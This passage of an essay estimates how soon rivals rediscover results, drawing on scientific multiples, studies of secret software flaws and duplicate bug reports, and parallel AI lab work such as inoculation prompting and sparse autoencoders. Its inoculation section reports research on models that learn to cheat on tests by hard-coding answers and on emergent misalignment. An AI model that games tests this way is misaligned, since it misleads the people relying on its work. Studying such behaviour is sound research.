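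The answer depends heavily on the period the percentage covers. Hill and Stein's 3% applies to the few months between submission and publication, but Clancy applies a similar figure to a full year. If the hidden period lasts four months, a 3% chance per period is about 9% a year. The average wait is then about 11 years instead of more than 30, and the chance that nobody finds the result in 20 years falls to 16%.

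Both calculations assume a constant rate, which is a doubtful assumption for races. Rivals often start at about the same time because a new tool or result has just made a problem solvable. Many will be partway through when the first team finishes, so the rate could be much higher a year later than in the months around publication. For proteins that nobody else was studying, the rate could stay near zero.

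The archive also records when a team collected its experimental data, so Hill and Stein can identify some teams that had collected data but not deposited a structure when a competitor published. From data collection to deposit, these teams took 1.4 years longer than teams scooped after depositing. They used the extra time to add structures and analyze what the protein does, and they were more likely to build on the winner's published structure. Their deposit dates therefore don't show when they would have finished if the competitor had not published.

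The estimate also depends on how important the idea is. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, which would leave only a 12% chance that nobody finds it in 20 years. The average wait would still be more than nine years, so even if a rival would almost certainly find a developer's method eventually, it could take many years to do so.

### When the first discoverer keeps quiet

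Longer waits are hard to measure mainly because once a result is published, the people most capable of finding it independently read about it and stop looking. Researchers then know only that the rival's wait would have been longer than the time observed. Statisticians can partly correct for this, but it is better to study cases where the first discovery stayed hidden, such as software flaws that their finders kept secret.

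Patents offer a limited test of whether secrecy leads inventors to duplicate work. The US patent office used to keep many applications secret until it granted them, which could take years. When it began publishing them 18 months after filing, later applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by 5–15%, according to a study by Lück and colleagues that Clancy describes. Some inventors had evidently been duplicating work they couldn't see. Most of the conflicts continued, though, which may mean that inventors don't search patent records very well.

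Wars have separated researchers for longer. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Clancy reports that the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike with each year of the war, as researchers moved toward different topics. If discoveries were inevitable once the time was right, the two sides should have kept making the same ones.

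The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians apart for decades. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done extensive work on such problems. This is one person's experience, and Clancy found it unclear whether the end of isolation greatly changed the quality of American mathematics. The most important Soviet results might have reached the West earlier, or Americans might have found them independently.

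Individuals have kept secrets too. The eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, recounts that others later rediscovered them. Merton treated this as support for his theory. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who first described microorganisms, concealed how he made his best lenses, and microscopes of similar power didn't become widely available until many years later. His case is probably the closest to a lab withholding a technique, because everyone could see what his microscopes had achieved but still had to work out the method.

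### Discoveries nobody else was near

People have proposed many examples of discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Such discoveries would be hard to find if every discovery were a potential multiple. A popular example is Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, which defined how much information a message contains and how much a noisy channel can carry.

Skeptics reply that Shannon's colleagues took up the theory quickly, which suggests that they had the background to appreciate it and that some might have been working toward it. Anyone who was close would have stopped when Shannon published in 1948. Norbert Wiener did publish a similar measure of information that same year. Shannon's defenders can concede this, because Shannon was unusual in how much he finished at once. He opened a field and answered most of its basic questions, which normally takes several people many years.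 Rivals might therefore have found the first useful piece soon but taken much longer to complete the whole theory. That fits Merton's description of a genius as someone who does the work of many. Shannon also took part in an ordinary multiple discovery. In 1956 he and his colleagues published a theorem about the greatest possible flow through a network, which two other groups proved independently at about the same time.

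Einstein's general relativity may be a stronger candidate. The mathematician David Hilbert arrived at its final equations within days of Einstein in 1915, but he was building on ideas that Einstein had already published, including the 1913 proposal that gravity is a curvature of space and time. The near tie shows how soon someone else could finish the theory after Einstein had disclosed the main idea, but not how long physics would have taken without him.

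A long period of neglect is more convincing, since the discovery was then effectively hidden. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until several researchers found the same laws around 1900. Mendel's work was more than 30 years ahead of its time, but a list of multiples would include it without showing the delay.

Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more inventors, working independently, arrive at almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. When only one inventor makes a discovery, he says, the cause is often an accident or experimental error. That makes sense, because an accident in one laboratory gives nobody else a reason to look in the same place.

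Whitty also finds that multiple discoveries in mathematics often follow an "unlocking idea" that everyone can read. In 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made separate advances on the gaps between prime numbers, after a breakthrough by three other mathematicians in 2005 had ended a stalemate of almost 20 years. Around 2003, three independent proofs of one theorem in algebra appeared, all depending on a result from 1987. Nobody had used the result in this way for 16 years, and then three people or groups did so at almost the same time, so a constant rediscovery rate would describe this history badly.

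Simultaneous discovery is less likely when a result requires specialized methods. In 1998, a student named Tom Fowler proved a 1977 conjecture about graph coloring, using an elaborate set of methods that only a small group of mathematicians had mastered. The group's members knew each other and coordinated their work, so Whitty considers the chance of a simultaneous proof very remote.

Clancy expects the longest waits for ideas that look important only in hindsight, because few people look for them beforehand. Potter's results are some evidence against this. His list includes inventions that people recognized as important only later, and the overall share of multiples was still high, but he couldn't separate these inventions from the rest well enough to compare them.

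A developer can estimate how likely rivals are to find a method by asking whether they already want what it does and have what they would need to find it. Several labs are probably working on a failure that shows up in everyone's models, especially if a recent paper suggests how to fix it. Other labs are much less likely to be close to finding a technique that one lab found by chance during an unrelated project, or that depends on tools only that lab has built.

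## Measured rediscovery of secret software flaws

Intelligence agencies, criminals and some security companies look for flaws in widely used programs and keep them secret, because the flaws give them a way into other people's computers. A flaw stays useful to them until the program's maker learns of it and releases a fix, called a patch. Security researchers call a flaw with no patch a zero-day. Anyone who holds one has to ask how soon somebody else will find it. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, argue that the answer should be a key part of a government's decision whether to report a flaw or keep it, since a criminal who finds the same flaw can use it against the public.

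Developers need to know how long independent rediscovery takes, and security researchers have unusually good records for measuring it. Software makers log who reported each flaw and when, and usually keep the report private until a patch is ready. Someone who reports the same flaw before then probably hasn't read about it. One company has also let researchers study flaws it was keeping secret.

### One company's stockpile

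Ablon and Bogart (2017), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, studied 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws) in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The data covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a company they call BUSBY. They checked which of the flaws outsiders had found and publicly disclosed. Outsiders disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile in the median year, 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and 40% over the full 14 years.

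They also estimated how long a flaw lasts before an outsider discloses it, using the 127 exploits with suitable dates. Their preferred model assumes a constant rate, like the basic gap formula, and gives a mean of 6.9 years. With that mean, a quarter of the flaws should become public within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three quarters within 9.6. Without that assumption, the estimates were 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years, so a constant rate fits quite well, apart from some extra early discoveries.

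Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would stay secret, including whether the program's source code was public, but they had too few disclosures to rule out real differences. A former manager of exploit developers told them that the best sign a flaw would stay secret for a long time was that other people had already searched thoroughly for flaws of the same kind.

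Hanno Böck, on the blog hboeck, objects that nobody could learn the rate of rediscovery from this data. To know how many of BUSBY's flaws others had found, the researchers would have needed to see every other secret stockpile. Ablon and Bogart couldn't get a rival's data, so they used public disclosures instead, an assumption they call "weak". If a rival found one of the flaws and kept it secret, their data would show it as undiscovered. Böck also complains that BUSBY is anonymous, left out 20 to 30 flaws as too sensitive and had an interest in the outcome. He accepts the seven-year lifetime, but only as a description of these particular flaws.

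His objection is right. For these flaws, 5.7% is a minimum for the chance that anyone found one within a year, but not for the chance that a particular rival did. Many people disclose flaws publicly, and one rival might find far fewer than all of them together.

### Two reports of the same flaw

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the software makers' records instead. They examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in two web browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used web encryption library. In the revised version, they found that at least two separate parties had reported 340 of these flaws, or 12.7%.

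| Software | Period | Flaws examined | Share with two or more separate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of second reports of a flaw came within a month of the first. For only 10 of Chrome's 195 rediscovered flaws did the second report come more than six months after the first.

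The 12.7% is the chance that someone else finds a flaw after its first finder. A finder that doesn't know whether it was first should use a higher number. Even if each of the 340 rediscovered flaws had only two finders, 680 of the 3,019 finders in the data, or about 23%, found a flaw that someone else also found.

Herr and colleagues corrected their first version because they had relied on Chrome's "duplicate" labels. Some of those duplicates came from Google's automated testing system reporting the same flaw twice, or from one person filing two reports. The remaining pairs may not all be independent, since researchers follow each other's disclosures and can see which programs are worth searching.

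Other errors make the count too low. A second finder has little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, and criminals don't report flaws at all. Records are also incomplete. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the study misses one of the best-known double discoveries.

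The two studies report different rates mainly because they count different things. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that professionals had chosen to keep and use, and counted those that outsiders later made public. Herr and colleagues started with flaws reported to the software maker, sometimes for a reward, and counted any second report, including one from the maker's own staff. Flaws that many people can find are more likely to end up in the makers' records. BUSBY's flaws may have been harder to find, or its researchers may have looked in different places. Still, Herr and colleagues think the RAND figure of under 1% in 90 days is too low, and their own three-month figures are 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

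Neither study compared two rivals' secret stockpiles. The closest evidence comes from hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak. That 20% rate is based on only five flaws from a stockpile of unknown size.

### From rates to waiting times

A developer needs a waiting time, and a rate gives one only if it stays constant. If a share s of flaws has a second finder within a period w, then e^(−λw) = 1 − s, so:

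mean wait = 1/λ = −w / ln(1 − s)

The RAND figure of 5.7% in one year implies a mean wait of about 17 years for a second finder. The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper reported that 12.57% of Chrome flaws had a second finder within 60 days, which implies a mean wait of 447 days, or about 1.2 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 14, and there are good reasons to distrust both.

The 17-year estimate conflicts with the RAND study's own mean of 6.9 years, partly because the 5.7% is a median across years, so a few years with many disclosures barely affect it. Shorter periods make the problem worse. The 90-day median implies a mean wait of 28 years, and the 30-day median is zero, which would imply that no flaw is ever rediscovered. The 6.9-year figure is a better estimate because it uses the actual dates for each exploit.

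The 1.2 years fails a simpler check. At that rate, 56% of Chrome flaws would have a second finder within a year, but the same paper put the figure for its whole dataset at 15–20%. The revised data show the same problem:

| Software | Second report within a month | Mean wait this implies | Second report within a year | Mean wait this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 6.9% | 14 months | 10.2% | 9.3 years |
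| Android | 13.9% | 6.7 months | 21.9% | 4.0 years |

Second reports become rare after the first few months. One possible explanation is that some flaws are easy to find and the rest are extremely hard. Suppose a tenth of Chrome's flaws would each take someone else one month on average to find, and nobody would ever find the others. Then 6.3% of all the flaws would have a second report within one month, 9.5% within three months and 10.0% within a year. The real figures are 6.9%, 9.5% and 10.2%.

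The other explanation is that many flaws are patched before anyone else reports them. Suppose someone else would take ten months on average to find each flaw, but Google patches flaws at a constant rate, after 1.1 months on average. In any month, an unpatched flaw is then nine times as likely to be patched as to be reported a second time. This gives the same percentages as before (6.3%, 9.5% and 10.0%).

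So these figures fit both a world where nobody would ever have found most of the flaws again and one where somebody would have found each of them in ten months on average. If a safety method behaved like these flaws, stayed useful for five years and took a rival one month to rebuild, the expected gap would be about 53 months in the first world and 9 in the second. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Researchers could narrow the range by counting each flaw only while it stayed unpatched, but Herr and colleagues leave the effect of patching times to later work.

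### Duplicate reports in 2026

These studies describe people searching with a variety of tools and skills. By 2026, many were searching with the same few large language models. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a public security mailing list that April, Jeremy Stanley (2026) described an "unending deluge" of reports from people using these models. Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping such reports under embargo while maintainers worked on a fix in private.

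Other maintainers on the list gave evidence for this. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said its developers were receiving duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix. *Security bugs*, a page in the kernel's documentation, now tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, "often on the same day".

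Only Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, gave a rate. He estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws were reported more than once, but gave no time period. Assuming a constant rate of rediscovery, the mean time to rediscovery would be about two and a half months if the second reports came within 30 days, and about seven months if they came within 90 days.

One list member, posting as ROI AI from a company's sales address, disagreed. This member had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. If a third of flaws drew exactly two reports and the rest drew one, a quarter of all reports would be second reports, and the chance of finding none in twelve would be about 3%. But the project may have had fewer duplicates than Samba, or its maintainers may not have finished checking.

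All of this evidence comes from maintainers' accounts of their own inboxes, not from controlled studies. Most of them work on large, popular projects that attract many people looking for flaws, and overloaded maintainers are likely to remember duplicates. Some duplicates arrive after the fix is public. Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* that people spend their time replying that a flaw "was already fixed a week/month ago".

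Even when two people do find the same flaw, their discoveries can be less independent than they look. In May 2026, the second person to find a Linux flaw accidentally disclosed it five days before the embargo ended. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that he used no AI and had spotted the problem in a public change to the code.

It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from people using the same models. Torvalds blames "different people finding the same things with the same tools", but the number of searches has also grown enormously. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, says that they rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day in about two years, and that daily duplicates "never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If reports fell at random on a fixed pool of flaws, ten times as many reports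 would produce about a hundred times as many matching pairs, even if everyone used a different tool.

Controlled tests suggest that AI rediscovers some flaws very easily and misses others. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten inexpensive models the files containing flaws that other AI systems had already found. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 others. Repeated runs of the same model found more flaws, and the same number of runs spread across different models found more still, because the flaws each model missed only partly overlapped. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the right files for six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

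A real rival would also have to work out which file to search, but it could use newer models and make many more attempts. The mixed results support the idea that some flaws are much harder to find than others. If someone is keeping a flaw secret, the average rediscovery rate across all flaws could therefore be far too low for that flaw if it is easy to find, or far too high if it is hard.

### How far the comparison goes

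Rediscovery should be slower for safety methods than for flaws in popular software. Everyone who searches Chrome for flaws is searching the same code, which already contains them, and it is usually possible to tell whether two people have found the same one. A safety method doesn't exist until somebody thinks of it, and a lab working on a problem may not know that the problem has a solution. Far fewer people can look for safety methods, because only a few companies can test a new training method on the most capable models, while anybody with a computer can search open-source code.

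In one respect, though, rediscovery rates for software flaws understate how easily a rival lab could catch up without disclosure. A flaw counts as rediscovered only when somebody finds that exact flaw, but a rival lab doesn't need the identical method. If three different techniques would give its models the same extra capability, finding any one of them ends the advantage it would have gained from disclosure. Counts of software flaws can't show whether AI models also lead rival labs to the same research ideas.

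A developer therefore shouldn't use 5.7%, 12.7% or a third as the rediscovery rate for a safety method. Software flaws offer only a rough comparison. A fix for a failure common to every lab's models is most like a flaw in popular code, which others often find within weeks. A technique built on one lab's own tools is more like the flaws in BUSBY's stockpile, where the average wait for a second finder was years.

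Ablon and Bogart report that experienced exploit developers can find a flaw from just a hint that it exists in a particular piece of code, so many researchers avoid discussing their discoveries even hypothetically. Announcing a result without the method is probably a weaker hint, because knowing that a problem has a solution narrows the search much less than knowing which code to read.

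## Methods that AI labs reached in parallel, and how independently

AI research groups have also reached the same methods at about the same time. Their papers are recent enough to carry exact dates, and often name the people who commented on drafts. Those names matter as much as the dates because they can reveal contact between the groups. Two groups that publish in the same month may have followed the same hint, exchanged notes or agreed on a release date. If so, the short gap between their papers is poor evidence of how long either group would have taken alone.

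### Inoculation prompting

Developers often train a model on examples that teach both something useful and something bad. For example, a set of programming solutions might pass the supplied tests only because each one hard-codes the expected answer. A model trained on them learns to cheat as well as to write code. Cleaning up the examples is expensive and sometimes impossible.

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions that go with the training examples, but not the examples themselves. During training, the developer adds a request for the bad behavior, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When the finished model is used without that request, it cheats much less than it would have after ordinary training. This is probably because a model told to cheat would already do so, and therefore learns little from an example of cheating. Without the request, the model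 could match the example only by becoming more inclined to cheat in general.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three datasets they tried.

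In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on small open models in four settings. In the coding setting, every training example contained a cheating solution. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still solved more problems properly after training than before. So the method has a capability externality, because it lets a developer get useful training out of flawed data.

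The two papers came out together in October 2025. Their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, explains that the groups learned of each other too late for a merger to make sense, so they coordinated the release and adopted a name from Tan's group. Without that coordination, the gap between the papers would probably still have been short.

A third version followed on 14 October. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning and called it recontextualization. The model writes its answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior, then trains on those answers as if it had been given more permissive instructions. This hardly counts as a third discovery, since four of the nine authors also worked on Wichers and colleagues' paper. Some of the group had also published the reverse effect on 14 August, in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*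 (Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout, 2025). They collected correct solutions that a model had written under instructions encouraging it to cheat, and removed those instructions before training. The trained model cheated more, even though none of the solutions involved cheating.

The two main groups were also connected. Daniel Tan was a fellow of MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and five of Wichers's co-authors listed MATS as their affiliation. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who advised Wichers's group, also gave Tan's group feedback, though their paper doesn't record when. Both papers cite the February 2025 study, co-written by Tan, that introduced emergent misalignment. That study had already found that training on insecure code didn't cause emergent misalignment if the training prompt asked for the code for educational purposes.

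Two groups probably reached the idea separately, within eight months of a paper that had come close to stating it. Neither group was a rival lab, and their papers contain no evidence about whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind was close to it. Wichers's group included Anthropic staff but Tan's did not, so if Anthropic had kept its own results secret, Tan and colleagues would presumably have published theirs anyway, and every competitor could have read about the method that month. Anthropic's publication therefore probably gave competitors the method hardly any sooner, even if none of them would have thought of it for years.

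This applies more to the central idea than to the details. Wichers and colleagues point out that Tan's group had not measured how well inoculated models learn new skills, which is what a competitor would most want to know. The groups also disagreed, in the discussion under the announcement, about data in which only half the examples were bad. Tan's group expected the method to work much less well on such data, but Wichers's group had found that it worked well on coding solutions mixed this way. A lab that had discovered only one version would still have learned something from the other.

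*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe inoculation prompting as part of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Later work found that it gives only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing. Individual neurons are often a poor guide because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, September 2022), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, studied a possible cause. A network can store more features (the things it recognizes) than it has neurons if it represents each feature as a combination of neurons and only a few features are active at once.

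A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these features again. It takes a vector x of the first network's internal activity and converts it into a list of feature strengths c, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the original vector from the list, giving x̂. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is large when the rebuilt vector is wrong. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, so it is large when many features are active. α sets the balance between the two. The resulting features tend to have one recognizable meaning each. For example, one responds only to apostrophes.

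Two groups published this result for language models within about three weeks of each other. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published first, in September 2023, with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They were affiliated with nonprofits and training programs, including EleutherAI, MATS and Apollo Research. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published Anthropic's version, *Towards Monosemanticity*, on 4 October.

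The groups had been in contact for a long time, directly and through a third group at the company Conjecture. In late 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge showed in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that the method could recover known features from artificial data. They cited Anthropic's superposition work as their motivation and thanked Trenton Bricken for his comments. According to *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a post by another group that reproduced the result, Bricken had also reproduced it at Anthropic. Lee Sharkey then became a co-author of Cunningham's paper. Anthropic also announced its plans publicly in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, which included a note by Bricken and others on addressing superposition with the same family of methods.

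Bricken and colleagues write that the outside researchers "independently investigated" the approach "in response to Toy Models". Both parts of that description are fair. *Toy Models* had named this family of methods, called dictionary learning, as one of three ways to find the hidden features. Both groups therefore started from the same published suggestion and finished about a year later. The three weeks between them show only how close two teams finished after one had publicly suggested the method.

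Sharkey and colleagues also influenced Anthropic. Anthropic spent considerable time on another of the three approaches, building models without superposition, and concluded that it could not work. It also tried several classic forms of dictionary learning before choosing a simpler autoencoder, which it describes as similar to Sharkey's. Sharkey and colleagues had been slightly surprised that such a simple method worked, as had other researchers they knew working on the problem. Their early publication may have saved Anthropic some time.

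Outsiders might not have needed Anthropic's published work on superposition. Cunningham and colleagues note that Yun and others had applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model in 2021, the year before Anthropic published *Toy Models*. But the importance of a published finding can go unrecognized for years, as it did with Mendel's laws, so Anthropic's work may still have saved outsiders time.

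Anthropic also used far more data. It trained its autoencoder on 8 billion samples of activity from a very small model, while Cunningham's group used about 7 million samples from a larger model in one of its main experiments. Anthropic's researchers found that more data gave clearer features, and developed a way to revive features that had stopped responding during training. A competitor that read only Cunningham's paper would have had the basic idea but would still have had to work out much of this itself.

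### Scaling laws that rivals already knew

Labs have stronger commercial reasons to hide capability methods than safety methods, so capability cases better show what happens when a lab keeps a discovery secret. One case concerns whether to use a fixed amount of computing power to train a larger model or a smaller one on more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make the model larger. With ten times the computing power, they would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text.

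In March 2022, DeepMind instead recommended increasing model size and training data equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. It demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its earlier Gopher. Chinchilla took about the same amount of compute to train but performed better because it had learned from more than four times as much text.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this. They don't say when those people found out or how Redwood knows, so nobody can calculate an interval from their account. If they are right, sharing the result saved no time for anyone at those two companies who was already using it, but it saved labs that hadn't found it the time they would have needed to do so.

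The case may also involve fewer discoveries than it seems to, because what OpenAI and Anthropic each knew could trace back to one discovery. Former OpenAI employees, including several who had co-written its 2020 work on scaling, founded Anthropic in 2021. They could have taken the result with them, or at least the doubts about the earlier advice that led to the result.

DeepMind could not have learned any of this from its rivals' publications. A lab that sees no competing paper is likely to assume its competitors don't have the method, and will then overestimate its lead.

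### Reasoning models

OpenAI may have made the opposite mistake about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers improve that reasoning through reinforcement learning. OpenAI was secretive about the technique at first, but Buck and Anders have heard a rumor that it wrongly believed the other companies already knew about it. If so, it made the same kind of error as structural biologists, who thought they were about nine times as likely to be scooped as they really were.

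The dates suggest that OpenAI's rivals were some way behind. OpenAI had a project called Q* by November 2023 at the latest. Buck and Anders treat it as an early form of o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared in the same week, with papers explaining how the companies had trained them. That was about four months after the release of o1 and, if Q* was an early form of o1, at least 14 months after OpenAI first had the method.

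OpenAI did not publish the details of how it trained o1, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. But it revealed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and with more time to think. Competitors therefore knew which approach to pursue and that it would work.

A simple calculation suggests that o1's release sped up its competitors. If they had needed four months on average to produce the first comparable model, both before and after o1 came out, the chance that none would have done so in the ten months before the release would be e^(−10/4), or about 8%. DeepSeek's preview came only about two months after the release, which makes a constant rate seem even less likely.

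But this is a single case, and other things changed over the same period. DeepSeek had a much stronger underlying model by the end of 2024, and reinforcement learning may not have worked as well on the earlier ones. A competitor could also have been partway to the same method when o1 appeared. News reports about Q* had been circulating since November 2023, so some information was public during the ten months.

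DeepSeek and Moonshot published what look like two discoveries almost simultaneously, just after both had seen OpenAI's o1. Both companies found that they could do without some elaborate search techniques that many researchers had expected to need. Their papers are good evidence that several capable teams could find a working method within months of learning that one existed, but much weaker evidence about how soon either company would have tried if OpenAI had released nothing.

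### What the rival would still have known

In each case, the groups shared more than an interest in the same problem.

| Method | Interval between known dates | Main links between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | None, because the groups coordinated their release | An earlier paper, a training program and an adviser in common |
| Sparse autoencoders | About three weeks | Anthropic's published suggestion, early results and direct contact |
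| Compute-optimal scaling | Unknown | Staff who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic |
| Reasoning models | 4 months from o1's release, at least 14 from Q* | A product that proved the approach worked |

When a case has a link, a developer should ask whether the rival would still have had the same help if the developer had disclosed nothing. Discarding every case with a link would leave almost no cases.

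Open literature is usually available to rivals whether or not a lab publishes its own findings. The February 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, for example, would have been available to everyone whatever Anthropic decided to publish in October. The paper made the two discoveries less independent statistically, but a rival could have used it too, so it should shorten the estimated rediscovery time. Applying that short interval to a method with no such precursor could underestimate how long rivals would take to find it.

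If rivals relied on a public hint that the developer's silence would have removed, their speed doesn't show how soon they would have found the method anyway. Without *Toy Models*, Cunningham's group would have had less reason to look for hidden features in this way, so Anthropic couldn't have used the group's speed to argue that *Toy Models* gave little away. For o1, the right estimate depends on the decision OpenAI was making. If it was going to sell the model anyway and was only deciding whether to publish the recipe, competitors would have had the hint in either case, and the four-month figure is the better guide. If it was considering keeping the whole project secret, the relevant wait was longer.

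Rumor is harder to classify. Buck and Anders report that some AI companies track gossip about their competitors quite well, and that Buck often hears about one company from friends at another. Much of this gossip would continue whether or not a developer published. But gossip doesn't reveal everything important. OpenAI's competitors apparently didn't know how it trained o1, and DeepSeek's V3 model surprised many employees of American labs.

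People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading labs as one closely connected ecosystem. Within about a month in 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, and Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, reportedly to return to OpenAI. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the outside work on sparse autoencoders, seems to have joined Anthropic after that work, since the reference list of *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows him as a co-author of Anthropic's interpretability papers from 2025.

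Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that a lab's algorithmic secrets often amount to a few sentences, perhaps only one, and that researchers frequently carry them between companies in their heads. Inoculation prompting fits that description, since it consists of asking a model for the bad behavior during training and no longer asking afterward. Anyone who heard that in conversation could try it the same week. A method that depends on months of tuning should leak more slowly, because one person is unlikely to remember all of it.

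Competitors can also learn from a model's outputs through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Toner describes a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation attempts. She thinks distillation clearly helps Chinese developers, though public information doesn't show how much, and she thinks other factors are at least as important. She also warns against assuming that Chinese progress rests only on theft.

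Distillation can pass on what a method achieves without revealing the method. A rival that trains on answers from an inoculated model might end up with a model that cheats less, without learning how the developer achieved it. Buck and Anders make the related point that developers of models anyone can download probably relied heavily on distillation, so they may be further behind in technique than their models' performance suggests. When a developer calculates leakage, a rival that already gets half the capability from the model's outputs has only the other half to gain from a paper. A rival can distill much less from a method whose benefits don't show up in the outputs, such as a tool for inspecting a model's internal activity.

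### What working inside a lab is worth

If secrets moved through these channels very quickly, an employee of a leading lab would know little that a well-connected outsider didn't. Buck tried to estimate the employee's advantage by comparing a job at a frontier lab with a crystal ball that shows everything Buck will know some months from now. Buck's median guess is that the crystal ball would have to see 2.5 months ahead to be as useful as the job to someone trying to make AI go well, and the company staff Buck has asked tend to agree.

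The figure is so low partly because labs now release new models soon after finishing them. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept o1 secret for ten. By contrast, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos about a month after it began using the model internally. Employees also learn mainly about their own company and hear about the others when the public does. Buck and Anders think there are few important secrets about how to design and train models, pointing out that the best downloadable models are not far behind the closed ones.

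Buck and Anders make an exception for safety training. Employees know much more than outsiders about how companies align their current models, what goes wrong and how they fix it. Very little is public about how the leading labs do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, or how they combine safety training with reinforcement learning for capability. Buck and Anders consider this the most important information that insiders have. A lab deciding whether to share its safety methods would be deciding about similar information, so an average across all kinds of information is likely to be too short for those methods.

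A mean rediscovery time of 2.5 months could be far too short for a method that a developer withholds. Much of what outsiders learn within 2.5 months reaches them because a company releases a model or publishes a paper, so the figure already reflects the kind of disclosure whose effect the developer is trying to measure. Withholding the method would remove that source. With a one-month rebuild, a 2.5-month mean gives an expected gap of only 1.7 months, which could therefore be too low.

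Buck was also estimating what helps a safety researcher, not what helps a competitor build a better product. The essay gives algorithmic secrets little weight partly because most of them don't seem to matter for safety. A competitor might highly value a training trick that Buck would find uninteresting, but its engineers could probably learn more from a passing rumor than an outsider could.

The guess is most useful as a warning against assuming that labs are isolated from one another, and it may not hold for long. Buck and Anders expect the insider's advantage to shrink for now as competition pushes companies to release models faster, but to grow sharply if one lab gets far ahead, perhaps by using AI to speed up its own research. That lab would be under less pressure to release anything, and gossip might stop too.

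### Why leaks still count

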